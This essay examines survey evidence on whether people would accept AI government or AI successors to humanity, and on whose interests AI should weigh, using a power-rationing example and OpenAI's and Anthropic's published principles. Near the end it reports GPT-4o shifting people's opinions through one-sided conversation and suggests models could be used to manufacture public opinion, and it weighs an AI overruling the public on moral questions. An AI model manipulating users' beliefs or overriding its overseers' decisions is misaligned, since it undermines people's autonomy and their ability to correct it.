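In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 1,100 people rated statements about what AI might do within ten years, with negative scores meaning a bad prospect. AI that makes political decisions averaged −50%, AI that humans can no longer control −46%, and AI that destroys humanity −43%. It is unlikely that respondents really consider AI making political decisions worse than human extinction. They rated the two about equally unlikely to happen (−17% and −20%), so perceived likelihood alone does not explain the result. Perhaps some saw the destruction of humanity as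 fiction and did not take the question seriously, or a minority rated it positively and raised the average.

### Young voters who would replace lawmakers

One poll seems to show far more support for AI rule. According to Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*, 41% of likely US voters aged 18 to 39 would support taking power from most human lawmakers and letting an advanced AI system control most public policy decisions. Another 49% were opposed and 10% were not sure. Smaller shares would let an AI determine people's rights (36%) or control the world's largest militaries (35%), and 56% opposed each idea. The poll covered 1,496 people in the autumn of 2025.

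The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, sponsored the poll. In an earlier Heartland-sponsored poll, Rasmussen Reports found that 77% of likely voters of all ages would support a law requiring developers to design AI to protect constitutional rights. Donald Kendal, who directs Heartland's Emerging Issues Center, concluded that AI "must serve people, not rule over them". An alarming figure about young people helps make that case, which is a reason to examine this poll's questions closely but doesn't prove that the figure is wrong.

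The wording favors a yes answer. Before asking for an opinion, Rasmussen Reports told respondents that some people suggest giving AI a more influential role and that many Americans are unhappy with the effectiveness of their officials and politicians. The question then began "If AI continues to improve" and mentioned no drawbacks. A respondent who is fed up with Congress could say yes as a protest, without thinking about AI replacing humans.

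The military question included a stated goal of reducing war casualties, which may have raised support. Some people also tend to agree with whatever a pollster proposes, which could help explain why so many support both AI that protects constitutional rights and AI that decides what those rights are.

Polling elsewhere has produced similar answers when comparing AI with politicians. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) describes a poll of 2,500 adults in seven European countries, in which a quarter preferred AI to politicians for policy decisions. In the same poll, 70% said that unchecked technological innovation could do more harm than good to society. Much of the support for AI government probably came from a low opinion of existing governments.

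Blue Rose and Rasmussen also asked about different things. The 68% in the Blue Rose poll wanted humans to make *all* major decisions, which might exclude someone who would let an AI set interest rates. Rasmussen's proposal left a minority of policy to humans and did not mention superintelligence. Rasmussen polled only people under 40, about a year before Blue Rose polled adults of all ages. Any of these differences could account for several percentage points, and nobody has varied them one at a time.

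Wording may explain most of another apparent contradiction. In the AIMS survey, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI in 2023, whereas 72% in the Blue Rose poll opposed legal rights for AI, which leaves at most 28% in favour. But the AIMS figure excludes people with no opinion. If they made up 15% of the sample, as they did on average for the 2021 questions about bans, support in the whole sample was

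0.38 × 0.85 ≈ 0.32

or 32%. The AIMS question also specified that the AIs were sentient. People who hear only "AI" may picture a chatbot or a company's software, and see no one there to protect. Opinion may have hardened over three years as well, so the remaining gap of at least four points is not a clean measure of how much sentience matters.

### Conservatives who favour AI government

In the Rasmussen results, 55% of young voters who called themselves conservative supported AI control of most policy, according to a Heartland press release carried by Mammoth Times (2025). If conservatives made up 30% of the sample, support among everyone else was about 35%.

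Conservatives, who seemed more willing than others to be governed by AI in the other survey, were slightly less likely in the AIMS survey to expect that AI welfare would be an important issue or that AI would need advocates. This is not what one would expect if moral concern for AI led people to accept its rule. However, the two surveys used different samples, and a forecast about AI welfare is not the same as concern for it.

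People can trust a chatbot's advice, or want an AI to govern because they expect it to do the job better, without granting it moral status. Careless answers could also have produced some of the 55%, so another pollster should repeat the question before anyone relies heavily on the result.

### Extinction when nobody comes after

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested whether people think human extinction would be *uniquely* bad, meaning much worse than a catastrophe that humanity could recover from. Their studies included 2,507 people from the British and American public and British students. Most thought extinction would be bad (78% in one American sample).

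Participants compared three outcomes based on a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. When given no further information, 83% of the British public, 88% of the American public and 66% of the students ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst. Those who did then said which step was worse, from no deaths to 80%, or from 80% to 100%. The first step kills four times as many people as the second, so anyone who chooses the second must care about something besides the number of people killed, such as the loss of humanity's future.

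The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions. The table shows how many of those who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British public | American public |
|---|---|---|
| People die, with no further information | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children, but nobody is killed | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
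| People die, and survivors would have gone on to a utopia | 77% | 67% |

The American result for infertility does not differ reliably from the 19% in the first row. Otherwise, the results from the two countries are similar. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the immediate deaths, but give more weight to the loss of the future when the scenario leaves out those deaths or when someone describes what would be lost.

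Most participants in the last row thought it uniquely bad to lose a wonderful human future, but they might still accept AI successors. They had read that, if everyone died, "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever", and AI successors might preserve both. The AI researcher who told Sigal Samuel that the human spirit would live on in machines could agree that the extinction in this experiment was uniquely bad, because nothing survives it.

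The results fit two different attitudes. Some participants may have wanted humans in particular to enjoy the utopia, while others may have wanted a good future for somebody and would have been content if happy AIs had it instead. In an earlier study of 183 Americans, people who thought the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence were somewhat more likely to find extinction bad (r = 0.22). If they reason the same way about happy machines, that belief could also make them more open to AI successors.

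People who work to prevent human extinction may disagree about AI successors. Schubert and colleagues found that people devoted to reducing existential risk consistently regarded extinction as uniquely bad. But some philosophers in this field count non-biological descendants as human, so they could regard extinction as uniquely bad and still accept a future without *Homo sapiens*.

More recent research has the same limitation. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people in the United States and China whether extinction within 100 years would be good or bad. In three samples, 66% to 70% said bad, 21% to 27% said neither, and 7% to 9% said good. One version of the question included the explanation that "no human being will ever live anymore" but did not specify whether anything else would.

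The 7% to 9% figure does not estimate how many people are successionists. A person with no interest in AI could call extinction good for the sake of animals, or because they think life contains too much suffering. Someone who would welcome AI successors could call extinction bad if they imagined an empty planet.

Participants' most strongly endorsed reasons for thinking extinction bad were that it would destroy all human progress, break a duty to protect future generations, and cause pain to the people who died. Most had pictured a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering. Their answers might change if humanity instead dwindled peacefully and left its knowledge to AIs, because there would be less pain and perhaps no loss of progress. The duty to future generations would remain unless people thought of the AIs as those generations. Participants also tended to think extinction bad even without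 suffering, so a peaceful handover would not remove every objection.

Coleman and colleagues also asked 251 Americans to rank eight goals for society. Preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. This may be because few people believe that humanity matters to the whole universe, or because those who do draw no practical conclusions from it, such as putting human survival first. The study included no questions about humanity's place in the universe, so its results do not show which explanation is correct.

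Researchers could test attitudes toward AI successors by adding a version to Parfit's thought experiment in which humanity ends but conscious, thriving AIs carry on its culture. If far fewer people then found extinction uniquely bad, their main objection would have been to losing the culture or the happiness, whereas a similar share would mean that they objected to the loss of humans themselves.

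### What can be inferred from moral status

In the absence of a direct test, one can try to calculate the answer from correlations that researchers have measured. Take the Polish correlation of −0.27 between anthropocentrism and the moral status people granted the robot Sophia. Nobody knows the correlation between granting AI moral status and accepting replacement, but suppose that it is 0.30. If anthropocentrism affects acceptance only by way of moral status, the correlation between anthropocentrism and acceptance is the product:

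−0.27 × 0.30 ≈ −0.08

That would account for well under 1% of the differences between people in how far they accept replacement. A study would need many participants to detect it. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the relationship is real. For a small correlation, the number of respondents required is approximately

(2.80 ÷ 0.081)² + 3 ≈ 1,200

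where 2.80 combines the usual threshold for significance (1.96) with the allowance for 80% power (0.84). The Polish robot study analysed 215 people, so it would have had only about a 22% chance of detecting a correlation this small.

The answer depends heavily on the invented 0.30. If the figure were 0.50, the implied correlation would be about −0.14, and about 430 respondents would be enough to detect it. If it were 0.10, the correlation would be −0.03, and researchers would need nearly 11,000. If people who grant AI moral status are less willing to accept its rule, as the result for young conservatives might suggest, the implied correlation becomes positive, and anthropocentric people would be slightly more accepting.

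The assumption that everything runs through moral status is even less secure. Without it, two correlations put only loose limits on the third. If r₁ is the correlation between anthropocentrism and moral status, and r₂ the one between moral status and acceptance, the correlation between anthropocentrism and acceptance must lie within

r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

Putting in the numbers gives

−0.08 ± √(0.927 × 0.910) ≈ −0.08 ± 0.92

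so it could be anything from about −1.00 to 0.84.

Geometry shows why the range is so wide. Each variable can be drawn as an arrow, with the correlation between two variables equal to the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The correlations with moral status, −0.27 and 0.30, correspond to angles of about 106° and 73°. If the arrows for anthropocentrism and acceptance lie on the same side of the arrow for moral status, the angle between them is the difference, about 33°, and their correlation is 0.84. If they lie on opposite sides, the angles add up to nearly 180° and the correlation is almost −1. The three arrows need not lie in one plane, so every value in between is also possible.

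Two known correlations determine the sign of the third only if their squares add up to more than 1. Because anthropocentrism correlates at −0.27 with granting AI moral status, the correlation between moral status and acceptance would have to be above 0.96, which would make them practically the same attitude. No pair of correlations in this field comes close to meeting this condition. The existing data therefore cannot show even whether people who rank humans highest are less willing than others to accept AI successors.

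A correlation near either extreme is unlikely, since attitudes of this kind are seldom so closely related. But even a weak correlation among people who grant AI the same moral status could change the estimate of −0.08 substantially. If the more anthropocentric of these people were slightly more accepting of replacement, with a correlation of 0.09, the overall correlation would be about zero. If the correlation among them were −0.20, the overall figure would be about −0.26, roughly three times as strong as the estimate.

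Loyalty to humanity, of the kind Bernard Williams described, could lead anthropocentric people to reject replacement however much moral status they grant to machines, which would make the relationship between anthropocentrism and acceptance more negative. Some of them may also like the idea of a powerful and incorruptible ruler, given that Polish research links anthropocentrism to right-wing authoritarianism. That would make the relationship less negative for AI government, though presumably not for extinction.

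A pollster could find out whether the correlation is positive or negative by asking a few more questions. The sample would have to be larger than 1,200, because yes-or-no answers don't record how strongly people feel. If attitudes follow a bell curve and 59% of people reject AI rule, reducing the answers to yes or no shrinks a correlation of −0.081 to about −0.064. Detecting that takes roughly 1,900 people, so a poll the size of Blue Rose's would be just big enough. For a future without any humans, which perhaps 7% of people would accept, the correlation shrinks to about −0.043, and detecting it takes around 4,300 people.

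## What values people want advanced AI to hold

People who reject AI successors may still expect to use AI, so they have a stake in whose interests it considers. Humans could stay in charge of an AI whether or not it gave weight to the interests of animals and other AIs. Developers could train an AI to count only human interests, to put humans first but give others some weight, to count all sentient beings equally, or to act on whatever a wiser AI concludes for itself.

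### Dividing a limited supply of electricity

Suppose a winter storm cuts the power to a town, and an AI controls a battery that holds 100 units of electricity. With 50 units, it could spare 50 people in a block of flats a night of severe cold. Another 50 units would relieve only their remaining mild discomfort. Alternatively, 50 units would spare 200 pigs in a barn a night of severe cold, or spare 1,000 sentient AIs equally severe distress from a failing computer. If severe suffering counts as 10 for any being and mild discomfort as 1, the suffering at stake is

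People, severe cold: 50 × 10 = 500

People, mild discomfort: 50 × 1 = 50

Pigs: 200 × 10 = 2,000

AIs: 1,000 × 10 = 10,000

The table shows how many units each group would get from an AI that tries to prevent as much suffering as possible, once it has decided whose suffering counts.

| Value given to the AI | People | Pigs | Sentient AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Humans first, others count one hundredth as much | 50 | 0 | 50 |
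| All sentient beings equally | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Whatever a wiser AI concludes | unknown | unknown | unknown |

An AI that valued only humans would heat the flats to a comfortable temperature while the pigs froze. It would help the pigs only for a person's sake, for example if the farmer faced ruin.

If others count one hundredth as much as people, the AIs' total falls to 100 and the pigs' to 20. The people in severe cold then come first, and the AIs come ahead of human comfort. But a low weight does not guarantee that humans come first. If the AIs counted more than a twentieth as much as people, their distress would outweigh the severe cold in the flats. Even at one hundredth, it would do so if there were more than 5,000 AIs, which could happen because software is easy to copy. Anyone who wants humans to come first however many AIs there are needs a strict rule, such as meeting people's serious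 needs before considering anyone else's.

Under equal concern, the people get no heat, which many would find outrageous. A defender of equal concern could reply that the example assumes a pig suffers as much from cold as a person does. Someone who cares about fairness as well as total welfare might prefer a lottery, so that everyone has some chance of heat.

Nobody can fill in the last row, because a wiser AI might agree with any of the other rows or reject this way of scoring suffering. People who left the decision to it would have to accept its answer before knowing what it was.

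### Which worldviews might favour each value

People's wider beliefs give some indication of which value they would choose, but these are predictions and not survey results.

An AI that considers only human interests should appeal most to people who score highest on anthropocentrism and strongly agree that the good of man outranks the needs of any other creature. Even they might hesitate, because someone can rank humans higher and still think that pigs freezing matters more than people being slightly cold. To choose such an AI, a person has to believe that animals' suffering does not count at all, or that a machine should not consider it. Religion does not clearly lead to this view, since many believers think the dominion God grants humans in Genesis includes a duty to look after other creatures.

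Some evidence suggests that few people would go this far. In the 2024 survey of AI researchers and the American public, the public agreed nearly as strongly that animals' welfare deserves protection for its own sake as that humans' welfare does. However, that question was not about how an AI should behave, and many who agreed presumably eat meat.

Putting humans first should appeal to a wider range of people, including Christians who believe God made humans in his image and secular people who share Bernard Williams's loyalty to the species. Their reasons differ, which would matter if the AI were sentient. Caviola and colleagues found that most people do not think an intelligent alien should put humans first. These people may not expect it of an independent AI either, but they could still want the town's AI to do so because it works for the town, as a lawyer works for a client. Someone who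 thinks humans are worth more in an absolute sense would want every AI to favour them, whoever built it.

Equal concern for all sentient beings should appeal to people who are low in both speciesism and substratism. Someone who is low only in speciesism might help the pigs and ignore the AIs. The public seems to lean that way, since the 2024 survey found far less support for protecting AIs with subjective experience than for protecting animals. This affects what "humans first" means in practice. If pigs count a tenth as much as people and AIs a thousandth, their weighted totals are 200 and 10, so the second half of the battery goes to the pigs.

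Successionists who object that human values are too narrow to guide the future have a reason to leave the decision to a wiser AI. So do people who believe that moral truths exist independently of anyone's opinion, if they think a better mind is more likely to discover them. Religious people often believe in such truths too, but they may think that knowing right from wrong requires a conscience or a revelation that no machine has. Williams, who denied that there is a cosmic point of view, would probably have taken an AI's conclusion as evidence only of which side the AI was on.

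### Rules the public wrote for a chatbot

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in AI, asked Americans to write rules for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* how they turned the answers into a "constitution" and trained a model on it. In this method, developers write a list of principles for choosing the better of two responses in some respect, such as honesty, and then train the model to favour responses that fit the principles.

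The 1,002 participants were representative of US adults by age, gender, income and geography, but the researchers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. The researchers supplied 21 examples to start the process. Participants voted on one another's proposals and could add their own after casting at least 30 votes. After removing duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant proposals, the researchers had 275 statements.

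Votes sorted the participants into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. To choose rules acceptable to both, the researchers multiplied the proportions of each group likely to agree. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree with a rule, its score is

0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

which falls just short of the cut-off of 0.723. The researchers chose that cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain as many separate ideas as the one Anthropic was then using for Claude.

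The resulting list has 75 principles, 13 of which refer to humans or humanity. They include contributing to the good of humans, respecting human autonomy, helping all human beings, and being unlikely to "control, rule, or lead humans". None mentions animals or the interests of AIs, although a principle against endorsing torture, slavery or cruelty could protect both. Participants rejected a proposal that AI should have emotions.

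Participants brought up AI ruling humans on their own, in several different proposals. One of the researchers' examples warned against threatening humanity, but none mentioned AI ruling humans. This is better evidence of a widespread concern than agreement with a pollster's statement, and it fits with polls finding that people want humans to make decisions.

The absence of animals from the constitution is much harder to interpret. None of the researchers' examples mentioned animals, and people thinking about rules for a chatbot have little reason to think of them. Someone may also have proposed a rule about animals that too few others supported. So the constitution shows that people want AI to serve humans, but not that they want it to disregard other beings.

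Participants also did not have to make difficult choices. Opinion on a typical statement was equivalent to about 88% agreeing and 12% disagreeing, but most people can agree that a chatbot should be respectful and honest. When proposals did involve a conflict, such as whether the common good should come before individual rights, neither side won enough support across the two groups. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask how to trade one principle off against another, a choice the AI with the battery would have to make.

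### Responses that people preferred

A year later, OpenAI used a different method, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, each reviewed between 5 and 20 requests on which opinions might differ. For each request, they ranked four possible responses and explained the ranking. All participants had to be able to read English.

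OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same responses according to its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. The model's rankings matched participants' rankings about 80% of the time. If that figure is the share of response pairs ranked in the same order, a random ranking would have matched about half the time. Agreement was especially high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

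These findings don't show whose interests people think an AI should count. Someone who wants AI to treat pigs as equals and someone who wants it to ignore them could both prefer a chatbot that admits uncertainty about a medical question. OpenAI also notes that participants judged each response without weighing one principle against another. The 80% figure depends partly on which model ranked the responses, since another might have applied the Spec differently.

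The public had limited power over the outcome because OpenAI's staff reviewed the proposed changes, adopted only some, and were less willing to change the rules with the most authority. This kind of exercise can more easily change how a chatbot discusses politics than whom it ultimately serves.

Neither company reports whether answers differed by religion, speciesism or anthropocentrism. Huang and colleagues could not balance their sample by race because they depended on the categories that a survey company tracked. Their two opinion groups came from voting patterns, so one might contain more religious people than the other, but readers cannot tell from the published analysis. These exercises therefore cannot show whether people who think humans are special in the universe want a different kind of AI. A future exercise could give participants a short anthropocentrism questionnaire and ask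 them to divide the electricity themselves.

### What the companies ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) was mainly about whom the company's models should obey. They were to follow OpenAI's fixed rules first, then the businesses that build products with them, then the people using those products. The document called the AI assistant "fundamentally a tool" and declared human safety and human rights paramount. It also committed OpenAI to keeping humanity in control of how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped.

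OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five core values in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and OpenAI explains it as understanding people and helping them pursue what matters to them. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it made the change because, as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address.

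An AI faithful to human intent is not quite the same as a humans-only AI, because people can intend to help animals. Faithfulness settles who decides, while the four values concern whose interests count. If an animal sanctuary ran the battery, a faithful AI might heat the barn before making the flats comfortable. If the local power company ran it and cared only about its customers, the same AI might let the pigs freeze. Pigs cannot give instructions, so their treatment would depend largely on who was instructing the AI.

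Two of the other values might give the pigs some protection. Harm minimization includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. As Newsroom America describes them, neither is explicitly limited to humans. But care also includes following relevant social norms, and most societies' norms let people treat pigs in ways they would never treat a person.

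OpenAI's updated Model Spec rejects the idea of letting a wiser AI decide. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose". The spec also requires models to support human attempts to oversee, correct or shut them down. Models may warn people about a mistake, but must then let them make it.

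Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, regrets that OpenAI removed a section telling its models to love humanity. OpenAI had described many of the deletions as style guidance, and he objects that loving humanity is not a style. The change could matter if people freely decided, in large numbers, to hand the future over to machines. An AI that loved humanity might try to dissuade them, while an AI that was only faithful to their intent would have less reason to object. However, Mowshowitz reports that the commitment to keeping humanity in control has not changed, and it would still be an obstacle to the handover.

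Anthropic's constitution from the time of the public exercise was as human-centred as the public's. Of its 58 principles, seven concerned humanity's safety, its good or its control over AI. One favoured responses in which an AI's preferences "prioritize the good of humanity over its own interests". This is close to putting humans first in a conflict with sentient AIs, though other principles discouraged the model from implying that it had any desires or feelings. No principle mentioned animals. Mowshowitz describes Claude's present constitution as emphasising character and virtue, in contrast to OpenAI's rules of action. An AI that relies on character has more room to extend its concern to pigs without being told to, but whether it does so depends on its character.

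Written principles are also an imperfect guide to how a model behaves. When Huang and colleagues asked whether society should ban dogfights to the death, the model trained on the public's constitution answered yes, because dogfighting is cruel and causes immense suffering. The model trained on Anthropic's constitution declined to give advice. Both constitutions contained a principle against cruelty and neither mentioned animals, so checking them for references to animals would not have predicted the difference. One pair of answers is limited evidence, but it shows that a model can oppose cruelty to animals even if its written principles never mention them.

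### Whether AI should follow the majority

Suppose most people are anthropocentric and want an AI that always puts humans first. One view is that developers should build it, because AI ought to reflect the public's values. Another is that building it would entrench a prejudice, much as an AI that followed majority opinion in a slave-owning society would have helped preserve slavery.

One argument for following the public is that people disagree about ethics and nobody has the authority to settle the matter for everyone. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that developers should look for principles that people widely regard as fair, using a process that gives no party an arbitrary advantage, rather than try to identify the true moral theory and program it into machines. A company that overruled the public about animals would impose its employees' ethics on all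 its customers. Dreksler and colleagues also value opinion research because it lets developers hear from the people AI will affect.

But AI will affect pigs too, and perhaps sentient AIs, and they cannot vote. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) sees the public constitution as a step towards more democratic AI, but points out that it still involves a kind of majority rule. Huang and colleagues tried to prevent the larger group from dominating by requiring agreement from both groups. That protects only groups whose members take part. Suppose 90% of each group supported a rule that human convenience always outranks animals' welfare. The rule would score

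0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

and enter the constitution. If animals' advocates formed a third group, and only 5% of them agreed, the score would fall to

0.81 × 0.05 ≈ 0.04

and the rule would fail by a wide margin.

Defenders of the public's role can reply that a third group like this would have a veto and that its members would vote based on their own beliefs, since pigs can't be consulted. Successionists could demand the same veto on behalf of future AIs and use it to block any rule that keeps humans in charge.

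The critics' best answer is that they need only a minimum standard that majorities cannot remove, not a veto. Ordinary constitutions protect minorities in this way, and OpenAI already treats human rights as something no customer can override. Developers could add a rule against inflicting severe suffering for trivial benefits, whatever the species. The AI could still rescue people from severe cold before it helped the pigs, but it could not leave the pigs to freeze just to make the flats more comfortable. Most people might well accept such a rule, given how strongly the public agreed that animals' welfare deserves protection.

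The best reply is that critics who call favouring humans a prejudice assume what they need to show, and Williams gave serious reasons for thinking it is not one. A company or an AI confident enough to overrule the public on this question may do the same on others, and people would find its mistakes hard to correct if the AI had learned to discount their objections. An AI that shares the public's faults can at least improve when the public does. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes the Spec as an evolving document that the company revises in response to experience and feedback.

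This reply is a strong objection to giving an AI moral authority, but a much weaker one to a minimum standard, which people could write, debate and repeal like any other law. It also does not help the animals that suffer while people wait for public opinion to change.

Following the majority also requires knowing what the majority wants. Dreksler and colleagues warn that survey results depend heavily on wording, sampling and timing. People might answer differently if asked whether AI should waste electricity on pigs while humans shiver than if asked whether it should let pigs freeze so that humans can be slightly warmer. It is also unclear which majority should count. Anthropocentrism is associated with less moral care for robots in the United States but only barely in Japan, and OpenAI accepts that no single set of defaults will satisfy everyone. If each country had its own defaults, AI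 could treat similar pigs differently on either side of a border.

People's stated values can also differ from their behavior, and an AI that learned from either could be said to reflect the public's values. One that learned from survey answers would probably give animals considerable weight, while one that learned from what people buy for dinner would give them very little.

One compromise is for AI to help people think before they decide. Under the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's models should consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to deliberate, but should not treat that prediction as the user's decision. The AI with the battery could tell the town's officials about the pigs and then follow their instructions, which would avoid both overruling the public and simply repeating the public's first reaction.

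An AI that chooses which considerations to raise can also change people's minds. GPT-4o did so in the experiment on digital humans, after a short one-sided conversation. A developer who preferred a humans-only AI could instruct a model to argue the opposite, then present the resulting opinions as the public's own.
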